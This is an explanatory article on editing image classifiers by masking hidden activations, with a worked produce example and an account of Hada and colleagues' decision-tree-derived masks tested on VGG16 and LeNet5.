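# Editing a classifier by masking its hidden activations

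## Hidden activations and the mask applied to them

Activation masking changes what a trained neural network predicts without changing its weights. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. Anyone who can run the network can also change the numbers in the middle layers, called hidden activations, as it runs. The simplest systematic way to do this is to multiply each neuron's activation by one number and add another. The mask is the full set of these pairs of numbers, one pair per neuron. Researchers use masks to find out which neurons a prediction depends on and to force or prevent particular predictions. Masking is closely related to activation steering, which usually adds a vector to the activations, and to model editing, which usually makes a lasting change to the weights.

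### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Suppose one sorts produce into apples, bananas and chilis from two measurements, redness (x₁) and elongation (x₂). Between input and output it has one hidden layer of three neurons:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Neuron 1 has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0; neuron 3 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −3. This example uses round numbers, but in a real network training sets the weights and biases. The total goes through an activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. The ReLU matters because it is nonlinear. Berzal (2025) points out in *DL101 Neural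 Network Outputs and Loss Functions* that a stack of layers with no nonlinear function between them is equivalent to a single linear layer.

A layer takes one list of activations and returns another. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) describes this feed-forward arrangement as the simplest and most common. The example's last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are raw scores, or logits: 2z₁ for apple, 2z₂ for banana and z₃ for chili. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1.

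A round red object with x = (3, 1) produces activations z = (2, 0, 1) and logits (4, 0, 1). The softmax outputs are 93.6% apple, 1.7% banana and 4.7% chili. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Apple leads chili by 3, and e³ is about 20, so apple is about 20 times as likely as chili. An edit to the activations changes the prediction only if it makes a different logit the largest.

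### The cut and the mask

A mask is applied at a chosen point in the network. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, write the network as f(x) = g(F(x)). The feature extractor F consists of the layers before the chosen point and outputs the activations z = F(x). The classifier part g consists of everything after it and outputs the prediction y = g(z). In the produce example, F is the hidden layer and g is the output layer with its softmax.

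The classifier can be split into F and g at different layers. If F does nothing, z is the raw input and the mask alters pixels, and if g does nothing, the mask alters the output directly, so the interesting splits are between these extremes. Hada and colleagues worked with two image classifiers, LeNet5 and VGG16, that divide clearly into convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by fully connected layers, which combine those patterns. They note that the division is less clear in other designs, such as ResNets. There is still a general reason to expect a late split to be useful. In Berzal's account, a softmax output layer trained in the usual way amounts to logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on features that the earlier layers compute.

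At the cut, the mask replaces z with

z̄ = μ× ⊙ z + μ+

where μ× is the multiplicative mask, μ+ is the additive mask, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Writing μ(z) for the whole rule, the masked network is g(μ(F(x))). F and g stay exactly as they were. This is a very small handle on a large object. VGG16 has 8,192 neurons at the cut Hada and colleagues chose, so a mask holds 16,384 numbers, while the next layer alone has more than 33 million weights.

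Masking activations is also coarser than masking weights, because zeroing an activation cuts that neuron off from every neuron in the next layer, while a weight mask can cut a single connection. *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) compares the two methods in the language model BERT. One zeroes chosen entries of a weight matrix, and the other zeroes chosen activations before they reach an intact matrix.

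For a single neuron, the mask is a pair (m, c), and a few pairs cover the cases that matter. The table applies these pairs to neuron 1 of the example, for the apple above and for a long red chili with x = (3, 3) and activations (0, 0, 3).

| Edit to neuron 1 | (m, c) | Apple: 2 becomes | Chili: 0 becomes | Prediction for the apple | Prediction for the chili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave alone | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | apple, 93.6% | chili |
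| delete | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | chili, 57.6% | chili |
| scale by half | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | apple, 66.5% | chili |
| reverse the sign | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | chili, 72.7% | chili |
| shift down by 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | apple, 66.5% | chili |
| replace by 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | apple, 99.1% | apple |

Halving and shifting have the same effect on this apple but different effects on the chili. For a single input, a mask can turn any z into any other by leaving the multipliers at 1 and adding the difference. Masking is a real constraint because each activation's multiplier and shift must be the same for every input.

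Reversal and downward shifts can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. The classifier part still computes an answer from them, but its training included no such values.

Replacement discards the value the neuron computed. Replacing all the activations gives g the same vector for every input, so a suitable vector can force any class that g can predict. Hada and colleagues remark that this makes the tampering very obvious, because the softmax values are identical for every input.

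Researchers call deletion and replacement ablation. The usual substitutes are zero and the neuron's average activation, and both fit the pattern (0, c).

### Cases that strain the definition

If a neuron's activation is zero, multiplying it has no effect, and only adding a constant can switch the neuron on. For example, the "Dog" neuron in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), a beginner's text, has a weighted sum of 3.596 and a bias of −5, so its activation is ReLU(3.596 − 5) = 0.

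The apple in the produce example has z₂ = 0, so no multiplier on neuron 2 can raise the banana logit. (Banana could still win if multipliers on the other neurons pushed the apple and chili logits below zero.) Adding 5 to z₂ raises the banana logit to 10, above the apple logit of 4. But the chili's z₂ also rises by 5, so the chili is classified as a banana too.

All this assumes that the mask acts after the ReLU, on the neuron's output. If the mask acted before the ReLU, on the total of −1.404, multiplying by −1 would switch the Dog neuron on, but adding 1 would not.

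Deleting a neuron by setting its activation to zero can introduce false information, because zero may itself carry meaning. CS 221M's *interventions*, a set of course slides, describes a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. For inputs 3 and 5, one neuron computes ReLU(5 − 3) = 2. The next layer multiplies that 2 by −100 and adds it to the smaller input, giving −197, which the ReLU turns into 0. The larger input passes through a parallel route, so the output is 5. If the neuron that held 2 is deleted, the smaller input is no longer suppressed, and the last layer adds 3 to 5 and outputs 8. In this network, a zero at the deleted neuron means that the second number is not the larger one, which is false for these inputs.

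A deeper limit is that the masked value of each neuron depends on that neuron alone, so what a mask can do depends on which neurons the network happens to have. Suppose the produce classifier stored the same information as u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂, with the next layer's weights adjusted to match. Its predictions would be the same, but a mask could no longer delete z₁, which took a single zero in the original network. An apple with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 has u₁ = 2, and so does a banana with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. Deleting z₁ would require u₁ to become 0 for the apple and stay 2 for the banana. No mask can do both, because the masked value of u₁ depends only on u₁, which is the same for the two fruits.

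So it matters whether the neurons are a natural set of axes or an arbitrary one. In a layer with no activation function, they are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that one can rotate the hidden activations of such a model in any way and keep the same behaviour by rotating the weights to match. A ReLU removes most of that freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special role of individual neurons to this feature of activation functions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that the only invertible linear changes that pass through a ReLU are reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor.

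The rescaling matters for masks because a multiplier of 0.5 has the same effect whatever a neuron's units, whereas the effect of an added constant depends on them. Adding 1 is a large change to a neuron that ranges from 0 to 0.1 but a trivial one to a neuron that ranges from 0 to 50.

Hada and colleagues tested the importance of the axes on VGG16. They multiplied the 8,192 activations by an orthogonal matrix, which blends them all without losing information. They then trained a decision tree, the same kind they use to build masks, to predict the class from as few of the blended values as possible. With one setting of the sparsity penalty, a tree trained on the original activations used 1,366 of them and had a test error of 7.91%. With the same setting, the tree trained on the blended values had the same error but used all 8,192. A much stronger penalty reduced the blended tree to 335 values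 with an error of 11.34%, compared with 9.56% for a tree that used 408 original activations. This second comparison is rough because the trees differ in size. The increase from 1,366 to 8,192 at equal error is clearer evidence that class information in this network is concentrated in small groups of actual neurons.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds that the choice of axes matters, but that no one set is necessary for a given accuracy. A mask is therefore specific to one trained network. Hada and colleagues did not explore how their mask would change if someone trained the same network again from a different starting point.

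### When an edit counts as controlled

Random damage to the activations will also change predictions, so a changed prediction is weak evidence of control. A controlled edit should meet three standards:

- It produces the intended change.
- It leaves the other predictions alone. A prediction that moves when it should have stayed is an off-target effect.
- It touches few neurons.

The last standard is the easiest to check, by counting the neurons whose pair differs from (1, 0). Hada and colleagues report that their masks depend critically on about 200 of the 8,192 neurons in VGG16 and about 40 of the 800 in LeNet5, or roughly 2% and 5%. The count matters because a mask that overwrites every activation can force a class without revealing anything about any particular neuron.

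A confusion matrix is the usual tool for the other two standards. It is a table that counts how often each row's class is paired with each column's class. When it is used to judge a mask, the rows are the original network's predictions and the columns are the masked network's. With no mask, the two sets of predictions are identical, so every count lies on the diagonal.

Suppose we want the network to classify every apple as a banana and to leave its other classifications unchanged. The original network sorts nine items into three per class: apples at x = (3, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 1); bananas at (1, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 3); and chilis at (3, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 2). Mask A adds 5 to neuron 2. Mask B deletes neuron 1 and adds 1 to neuron 2.

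| Original prediction | A: apple | A: banana | A: chili | B: apple | B: banana | B: chili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| banana | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| chili | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The apple row shows the intended change, and the other rows show the off-target effects. Mask A changes only one neuron and converts all three apples, but it also converts all three chilis, so the network now classifies every input as "banana". Mask B converts two of the three apples and changes one of the six other predictions. Which mask is better depends on how serious an error is, but only B comes near the stated goal.

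If the network should instead never predict class k, the diagonal entry for k should fall to zero and its share should spread across the rest of that row, with the other rows unchanged. If the network should always predict k, all predictions should be in column k, as with mask A. This second test is easier to pass because no other predictions need to be preserved.

A shorter workshop version of *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) labels the rows of its mask matrices "original net". Many evaluations instead use the true labels for the rows and compare a matrix from before the edit with one from after. This comparison can miss changes that cancel. For example, if an edit corrects one apple that the network had called a chili but makes the network call a previously correct apple a chili, the two matrices are identical although two predictions changed.

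Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used confusion matrices to judge edits to ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a set of ten classes. His method scales all the final-layer weights that leave a given neuron by a common factor, which has the same effect as multiplying the activation by that factor. Replacing the multiplier with scaled weights is called folding. Suppressing a learned "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with minimal off-target effects. Suppressing a "tower" feature, by contrast, lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. For someone aiming only at petrol pumps, the improvement on chain saws is an off-target effect. Flovik's rule scales each of the 512 activations according to its share in the feature, so even a precise edit can involve many neurons.

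Rates taken from such a table need to be read alongside the size of the group each one applies to. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) edits a layer whose activations stand for named concepts, using labels of the concepts present in each image. On the ImageNet photographs, the edit corrected 41.08% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.67% of the right ones. The second rate applies to a much larger group, because the network was right 81.74% of the time before the edit. The corrections added about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy and the new errors removed about 2.2, so accuracy rose to the reported 87.06%. On a data set of bird species, the edit corrected 60.67% of the errors and changed 9.92% of the right answers, and the new errors cancelled more than half of the gain.

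## Building a mask from a decision tree

A mask for VGG16 has thousands of entries to set, and it is hard to tell from the network's weights which neurons favour which class. To find out, Hada and colleagues train a decision tree, called a mimic tree, to do the same job as the classifier part g. They use the tree's weights to decide which neurons to delete, and then put the resulting mask into the original network. The masked network runs without the tree.

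### Sparse oblique trees

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of two-way choices. The input starts at the top node, the root. Each decision node sends it to a left or a right child until it arrives at a leaf, which holds a class label. In the most common kind of tree, the axis-aligned tree, a node compares a single feature with a threshold. An oblique tree uses a weighted sum of features. Here the features are activations, and a node with weights w and bias b computes the score

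w · z + b

where w · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The input goes right if the score is zero or more and left if it is negative. In a sparse oblique tree most of the weights are zero, so each node depends on relatively few neurons.

Axis-aligned trees are easy to read one node at a time, but they work poorly with thousands of correlated activations. Hada and colleagues trained one on the VGG16 activations with CART, a standard algorithm. The tree had 1,381 nodes and up to 54 levels, and it misclassified 21.2% of the test images. Their sparse oblique tree had 39 nodes, a depth of 6 and an error of 7.9%, close to the network's 6.8%.

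Those two trees differ in both training algorithm and node type. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025), a follow-up, helps to separate the two factors by training trees on the activations of a LeNet-5 network that classifies pictures of clothing. Most of the improvement there came from letting a node combine neurons. A CART tree had a test error of 23.4%, an axis-aligned tree trained with the newer algorithm had 21.8%, and an oblique tree trained with that same algorithm had 11.7%.

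### Training the tree

The training minimizes

E = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum runs over the training inputs. The loss L is large when the tree's prediction T(zₙ) disagrees with the true class yₙ. The second sum runs over the decision nodes, and ‖wᵢ‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of node i's weights. An ℓ1 penalty tends to make weights exactly zero instead of merely small, and λ sets its strength. On VGG16, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 cut the number of neurons in use from 4,423 to 1,366, while the test error rose by only 0.28 percentage points. Hada and colleagues chose the second tree as their mimic. (They trained it on the true classes, not on the network's predictions. The network made almost no errors on its training images, so the two sets of labels are nearly the same.)

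Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, does not work on this objective, because a small change in a node's weights either leaves an input's path as it was or switches it abruptly. Hada and colleagues use Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018) introduced in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*. In outline:

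1. Start with a complete tree that has random weights. For VGG16 it had a depth of 6 and 127 nodes.
2. Work from the bottom level to the root. No input reaches two nodes on the same level, so the algorithm can improve each of them separately.
3. At a leaf, set the label to the most common class among the training inputs that arrive there.
4. At a decision node, hold the rest of the tree fixed and find out which child would classify each arriving input correctly. Label the input "left" or "right" accordingly. Ignore any input that both children get right or both get wrong, because this node cannot change its outcome. Then fit a linear classifier, with the ℓ1 penalty, that separates the lefts from the rights.
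5. Repeat until the objective stops falling, and then prune. Branches that no input reaches can go, and so can a node whose weights are all zero, because it sends every input the same way.

Step 4 replaces the hard problem of optimizing a whole tree with a series of ordinary two-class problems. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali ran TAO on an oblique CART tree for handwritten digits, the test error fell from 11.03% to 5.66% and the number of decision nodes fell from 410 to 230.

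TAO still finds only a local optimum, so a different random start could produce a different tree and a different mask. Hada and colleagues tried five starts on VGG16 and got very similar results. Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, as *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) notes, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali give no bound on how far a TAO tree may fall short of it.

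Most of the evidence for TAO comes from the group that developed it. The 2019 comparison, which found TAO more accurate than older algorithms on nearly all data sets, is by the same researchers as the masking work. Outside researchers have had to write their own versions because, according to *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023), the developers had not released their code. *Flexible Modeling and Multitask Learning using Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (2022) also uses its own implementation. In its tests, oblique TAO trees usually needed more depth than "soft" trees, in which an input follows every branch to some degree. The paper suggests that this may be due to TAO's local search. Soft trees are less useful for masking, though, because forcing a node's score to be positive would shift an input's weight towards one branch without closing the other.

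### Node-Mask: forcing one decision

The basic step in building a mask is a procedure called Node-Mask. It takes one decision node and one direction, and returns a mask that sends every input at that node in that direction. It has two premises:

- No activation is negative. This holds for anything that comes out of a ReLU.
- The node's bias is zero.

Sort the neurons by the sign of their weight at the node into S₋ (negative), S₀ (zero) and S₊ (positive). The neurons in S₀ contribute nothing, so the score is

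w · z = Σ over S₋ of wⱼzⱼ + Σ over S₊ of wⱼzⱼ

Every term in the S₋ sum is a negative weight times a non-negative activation, so the sum is at most zero. Similarly, the S₊ sum is at least zero. Deleting all the neurons in S₊ therefore leaves a score of zero or less, which sends the input left (apart from a tie at exactly zero). Deleting all the neurons in S₋ leaves a score of zero or more, which sends it right. This depends only on the signs of the weights and activations, so it holds for activations of any size and for new inputs as well as the training data.

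The multipliers are therefore:

| Direction | Neurons in S₋ | Neurons in S₊ | Neurons in S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | * |
| right | 0 | 1 | * |

The asterisk means the multiplier can be any real number. A neuron in S₀ has no weight at this node, so changing its multiplier doesn't change the score.

If every neuron the mask keeps has an activation of zero, the score is exactly zero and the input goes right, even when the goal is to send it left. To prevent this, the additive mask adds a small positive constant to each kept neuron, which makes the score strictly negative. (In the workshop version of the paper, Hada and colleagues write the masked score as strictly negative even before this addition, which is incorrect when the kept activations are all zero.) They recommend the constant even when a score of zero is unlikely, because it moves the score further from the boundary and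 so makes the network more likely to follow the tree.

The choice of left and right is a convention, so anyone implementing the method should check it. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe the same procedure for a tree that sends an input left when its score is zero or more, which swaps the two columns of ones and zeros.

### Combining the masks of several nodes

Most goals involve more than one node, but the network gets a single mask, and that mask affects every node of the tree at once. Hada and colleagues merge the separate masks, neuron by neuron, with what they call an extended AND:

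- If any node's mask has a 0, the result is 0.
- If there is no 0 but at least one 1, the result is 1.
- If every entry is a wildcard, the result is a wildcard.

A neuron gets a combined multiplier of 1 only if it helps at one or more nodes and does no harm at the others. The additive mask is built last, from these combined multipliers, so that raising the activation of a neuron with a multiplier of 1 cannot push an input the wrong way at any node the mask is meant to control.

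Suppose a tree takes five neurons as inputs, and we want every example to go left at the root and then right at the root's left child. The table shows the weights at these two nodes and the resulting masks.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root weights | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Root mask (go left) | 0 | 1 | * | 0 | 1 |
| Left child's weights | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
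| Left child's mask (go right) | * | 1 | 0 | * | 0 |
| Combined mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take an input with activations z = (1, 2, 5, 1, 0.5). Without a mask, its score at the root is 2 − 2 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, so it goes right. The combined mask changes the activations to (0, 2, 0, 0, 0). The root score becomes −2, so the input goes left. Its score at the left child is 2, so it then goes right, as intended.

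Neuron 5 shows why the root's mask is not enough on its own. Its weight is negative at both nodes, which helps at the root but hurts at the left child. With only the root's mask applied and the wildcard set to 1, the activations would be (0, 2, 5, 0, 0.5). The root score would be −3, but the left child's score would be 2 − 10 − 0.5 = −8.5, so the input would go left there too.

If an input has z₂ = 0, all five activations are zero after masking, because the mask sets the other four to zero. The root score is then zero, and the input goes right. Adding 0.1 to neuron 2 gives a root score of −0.1 and a left-child score of 0.1, so the input follows the intended path. A score of exactly zero is unlikely when a mask keeps dozens of neurons, but this mask keeps only one.

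### Why the root has the most influence on the mask

Every path to a leaf starts at the root, so the mask for any target class must remove the neurons whose weights there have the wrong sign. In ordinary TAO trees, the root also tends to have the most non-zero weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán attribute this to the training objective. Node i's share of the objective, divided by the number of training inputs that reach it, Nᵢ, is the average loss plus (λ/Nᵢ)‖wᵢ‖₁. All the training inputs reach the root, so the penalty per input is weakest there.

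Their remedy is to multiply each node's penalty by Nᵢ raised to a power α. Ordinary TAO corresponds to α = 0, and α = 1 gives every node the same penalty per input. In their LeNet-5 network, which has 400 activations at the cut, a tree with α = 1 used 122 neurons at the root, and one with α = −0.25 used 341. The trees also used different values of λ, so α does not explain the whole difference, but the larger α did go with the sparser root, as the formula predicts. The tree with the sparser root also had the lower test error, 11.7% against 13.0%.

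### Four goals and what the tree guarantees

Hada and colleagues use Node-Mask for four purposes. The guarantees in the table apply to the masked tree, not the masked network. These guarantees also assume that the two premises hold and that every controlled node keeps at least one neuron that pushes in the right direction.

| Goal | Where to apply Node-Mask | Guaranteed in the tree | Not guaranteed |
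|---|---|---|---|
| All to class k | every node on the path from the root to a leaf of class k | every input reaches that leaf | nothing further to preserve |
| None to class k | the parent of each leaf of class k | no input reaches a leaf of class k | that other inputs keep their class |
| Class k₁ to class k₂ | the shared parent of the two leaves | any input that reaches the parent becomes k₂ | that every k₁ input still reaches the parent, or that other inputs keep their class |
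| None to a subset of classes | the node just above the branch to cut off | no input reaches a leaf in that branch | that other inputs keep their class |

"All to class k" has the most complete guarantee because the mask controls every decision on the path. If class k has several leaves, Hada and colleagues take the union of their masks. Sending every input to just one of those leaves would be enough, and it is safer. If the union keeps every neuron that any of the masks keeps, it could restore a neuron that must be deleted to follow one of the paths.

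The masks for the other goals control only part of the tree, and the neurons they delete may also have weights at nodes that should work as before. Hada and colleagues acknowledge this for "none to class k". The same problem affects "class k₁ to class k₂", where it can divert even the inputs that the mask targets.

In the five-neuron tree, suppose the root's left child has two leaves, apple on the left and banana on the right, and the goal is to turn apples into bananas. Node-Mask at that child gives (*, 1, 0, *, 0). The wildcards should be 1, because neurons 1 and 4 have no weight at the child but do have weights at the root. An apple with z = (1, 1, 2, 0, 1) has a root score of −1 and a child score of −4, so it correctly goes left twice. The mask changes z to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which raises the root score to 1. The apple now goes right at the root and never reaches the child, where the mask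 would have made it a banana. Instead, it gets a class from the right side of the tree. Adding a small constant such as 0.1 to neuron 2 does not help, because it lowers the root score only to 0.9.

The guarantee would be complete if the deleted neurons had no weight anywhere else. Sparse trees come closer to meeting this condition than dense ones, which is another reason to use the ℓ1 penalty.

"Class k₁ to class k₂" has a further restriction. The two classes must be siblings, meaning that their leaves have the same parent, and k₁ should have no other leaf. Class k₂ may have as many leaves as it likes. The restriction excludes most pairs. Hada and colleagues also trained a sparser VGG16 tree, with λ = 33, that has exactly one leaf for each of the 16 classes. Only six of its 120 possible pairs are siblings:

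- warplane and airliner
- school bus and fire engine
- tiger cat and white wolf
- goose and Siberian husky
- container ship and speedboat
- bald eagle and coral reef

The recipe can turn fire engines into school buses, but it has no mask for turning fire engines into lions.

Removing a subset of classes likewise depends on the shape of the tree. In this tree, the warplane, airliner, school bus, fire engine and sports car leaves form a whole branch, so Node-Mask can cut off all five at a single node. The node's other child is the goldfish leaf, so the tree classifies every input that still reaches the node with the mask in place as a goldfish. The deleted neurons may also have weights at the root, so some vehicles could take the other branch there and end up in other classes. Removing only the airliner and the lion would take masks at two nodes, combined with the extended AND. If a class also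 has a leaf outside the removed branch, the tree could still predict it.

### When the premises fail

**Negative activations.** Many activation functions can return negative values, and a negative weight times a negative activation is positive. In the worked example, if z₂ were −1, the masked root score would be 1 and the input would go right. Adding 0.1 would not correct this. A larger constant restores the guarantee if the activation function has a lower limit. The tanh function never falls below −1, so adding 1.1 to each kept neuron makes them all positive. GELU, which is common in language models, never falls below about −0.17, so a much smaller constant is enough. A leaky ReLU has no lower limit, so one can only choose a constant that covers the activations seen in the data. The same problem arises with an ordinary ReLU if the mask is applied before it.

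**Nodes that conflict.** The extended AND can delete every neuron that a node needs. Hada and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the combined mask is zero everywhere, and consider it unlikely when the weights are sparse. But a mask can fail without being zero everywhere. Suppose the root weights stay the same, the left child has weights (−1, 1, 2, 0, 0), and the goal is to go left at both nodes. The root's mask is (0, 1, *, 0, 1) and the child's is (1, 0, 0, *, *), which combine to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Neuron 5 sends inputs left at the root, but it has no weight at the child. The child's score is therefore zero for every input, even with a constant on neuron 5, and all inputs go right.

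A less restrained additive mask can still reach the leaf. Adding 1 to neuron 1 and 2 to neuron 5 gives a root score of −2 or lower and a child score of −1. But this mask restores a neuron that the multipliers had deleted, and its constants are no longer small, so it is closer to replacing all the activations with a fixed vector.

Hada and colleagues report that the biases in their trees are negligible compared with the length of the weight vectors. They observed this in particular trees, and neither the training objective nor TAO requires the biases to be small. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali trained trees on the pixels of handwritten digits, and those trees have clearly nonzero thresholds, including one of 3.58.

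The VGG16 results also contain a discrepancy. In the workshop version, the figure of the λ = 33 tree has a bias of −1.07 at the node that separates the vehicles from the goldfish and −0.61 at the node that separates the lion from four other animals, but the bias is always zero according to the caption. For the mimic tree, Hada and colleagues scaled each weight vector to a length of 1. If they did the same here, a bias of −1.07 is substantial. However, the masks in their experiments came from the λ = 1 tree, whose biases are zero according to the longer version of the paper, so the discrepancy does not directly affect those masks.

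A negative bias makes it easier to send inputs left than right. At the goldfish node, deleting the neurons with positive weights leaves a score of −1.07 or lower, so every input goes left towards the vehicles. To send inputs right, the mask deletes the neurons with negative weights, but the remaining neurons must still contribute at least 1.07, and an input that barely activates them will go left. Cutting off the vehicle branch and sending everything to goldfish both require inputs to go right at this node. The additive mask can make up the shortfall if its constants are large enough. For example, if the positive weights at that node summed to 5, adding 0.22 to each of those neurons would contribute 1.1.

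### From the tree to the network

Even when both premises hold, the guarantees apply to the masked tree T(μ(F(x))), but the goal is to control the masked network g(μ(F(x))). Hada and colleagues state that they can guarantee nothing for the masked network. They expect it to behave like the masked tree because the tree mimics the network well, and in their experiments the masked network mostly did.

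The mimic's accuracy doesn't justify that expectation. The tree and the classifier part agree on activations that real images produce, but a mask creates activations that perhaps no image would produce. The additive mask can take them further from the normal range than the word "small" suggests. For the single photograph that illustrates their method, Hada and colleagues plot the average activation in each of several groups of neurons. The averages are below about 0.3 without a mask and above 1.1 with the mask that forces "Siberian husky", so the added constants appear to be several times larger than a typical activation.

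Wildcards can also make the tree and the network disagree. In the VGG16 mimic tree, 83% of the neurons have no weight at any node, so their values don't affect the tree's prediction. The network's next layer still has weights for all of them, so an arbitrary multiplier can change the network's prediction without changing the tree's. Leaving their multipliers at 1 at least gives the classifier part the values it would normally receive from those neurons.

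## How tree-derived masks performed on two image classifiers

A mask that controls the mimic tree might not control the network, so Hada and colleagues tested their masks in two image classifiers, VGG16 and LeNet5. They compared the predictions with and without a mask for every training and test image. Masks meant to assign every image to one chosen class worked for every class in both networks. The more selective masks mostly worked, but they failed to change the predicted class of some images and wrongly changed that of others.

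### The two networks and their mimics

Hada and colleagues took a pretrained VGG16 and trained it further on 16 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each class had 1,000 training images, 100 validation images and 200 test images, all at 64 × 64 pixels. They also trained LeNet5, a much smaller network, on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits.

| | VGG16 | LeNet5 |
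|---|---|---|
| Classes | 16 | 10 |
| Activations at the cut | 8,192 | 800 |
| Network's training error | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Network's test error | 6.79% | 0.61% |
| Mimic tree's training error | 0% | 1.28% |
| Mimic tree's test error | 7.90% | 1.67% |
| Nodes in the tree | 39, of which 20 are leaves | 27, of which 14 are leaves |
| Activations the tree uses | 1,366 (17%) | 505 (63%) |

Both cuts come just after the last convolutional layer. Such a layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image, so it has far fewer filters than activations. The layer sizes imply 512 filters in VGG16 and 50 in LeNet5, each applied at 16 positions. The mask has a separate multiplier and constant for every position, so it can delete a filter's output in one corner of the image and keep it elsewhere.

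The LeNet5 tree makes almost three times as many test errors as the network, although both error rates are low. Hada and colleagues could have used a tree with a 1.46% error rate but preferred a sparser one.

A tree and a network can have similar error rates and still disagree on individual images. On the VGG16 test set, their error rates are consistent with disagreement on anywhere from 1.1% to 14.7% of the images. Hada and colleagues compared the two sets of predictions directly and found an almost purely diagonal confusion matrix, so the true figure must be well below the upper limit. On the training set, the two disagree on exactly 0.2% of the images, because the tree makes no errors there and the network misclassifies 0.2%.

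The results also depend on where the network is cut. When Hada and colleagues trained trees directly on MNIST pixels, the best one had 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%, compared with 27 nodes and 1.67% for the tree trained on LeNet5's activations. They add that masks on the pixels are far less successful if they have to work for nearly all images.

### Deleting the neurons that the tree ignores

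In one test with no target class, Hada and colleagues deleted all 6,826 VGG16 activations that the mimic tree does not use and ran the network on the remaining 1,366. Its predictions stayed almost the same. LeNet5's predictions also stayed almost the same without the 295 activations that its tree does not use.

The tree cannot show what its unused neurons do in the network. Deleting them all at once does almost no harm, but they may still carry information. An ℓ1 penalty tends to keep one of several neurons that carry the same information and drop the rest, so many of the deleted neurons may duplicate ones that were kept. Hada and colleagues suggest that the deleted neurons are practically redundant, or that they matter for only a few images.

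### Forcing one class

The "all to class k" masks were the most reliable. Hada and colleagues built one for each of the 16 photograph classes and each of the 10 digits. Every confusion matrix has the ideal form, a single bright column at class k, on both training and test images.

They also tried two of the masks on a photograph from outside the data set. VGG16 gave "bald eagle" a probability close to zero without a mask, but predicted that class with high confidence once the bald-eagle mask was applied.

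This is also the easiest goal, and the additive mask may account for much of the result. In the example photograph, the bald-eagle mask raises the average activations of the neuron groups to about 1.3 to 1.4. Natural inputs do not seem to come near those values. When Hada and colleagues cropped the photograph by hand until its activations resembled the Siberian-husky mask's pattern, the averages still did not exceed about 0.35.

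They do not state the constants they added. If the constants are as large as these averages suggest, the neurons the mask keeps pass on nearly the same values for every image, and the mask comes close to replacing the activations with a fixed vector. The experiments do not separate the effect of the deletions from that of the constants.

### Removing one class

The "none to class k" masks generally worked, but better for some classes than for others. In both networks, some images were still classified as class k.

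No input can reach a leaf of class k in the masked tree, so the masked network and the masked tree disagree on every image that the network still assigns to class k. A likely reason is that some of the neurons the tree ignores duplicate the evidence for class k, and the mask leaves them on. One could check this by deleting these neurons as well as applying the mask. Deleting them alone did little harm, but Hada and colleagues do not report the combination.

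### Turning one class into another

Hada and colleagues show selected examples of "class k₁ to class k₂" masks. In VGG16, the masks turned each class into the other for three pairs: airliner and warplane, fire engine and school bus, and container ship and speedboat. In LeNet5, they turned 4 into 9, 9 into 4, 3 into 8, 8 into 3, and 1 into 7. These masks worked well, with a small leak.

In the paper, Hada and colleagues describe the leak in two ways. For VGG16, they write that a small share of the k₁ images end up in a class other than k₂. For LeNet5, they write that a few images from other classes end up in k₂, and in the workshop version they describe VGG16 that way too. The plots support the second description. They show a faint vertical bar in column k₂, and since each row holds the images of one original class, the bar means that images from many classes moved into k₂.

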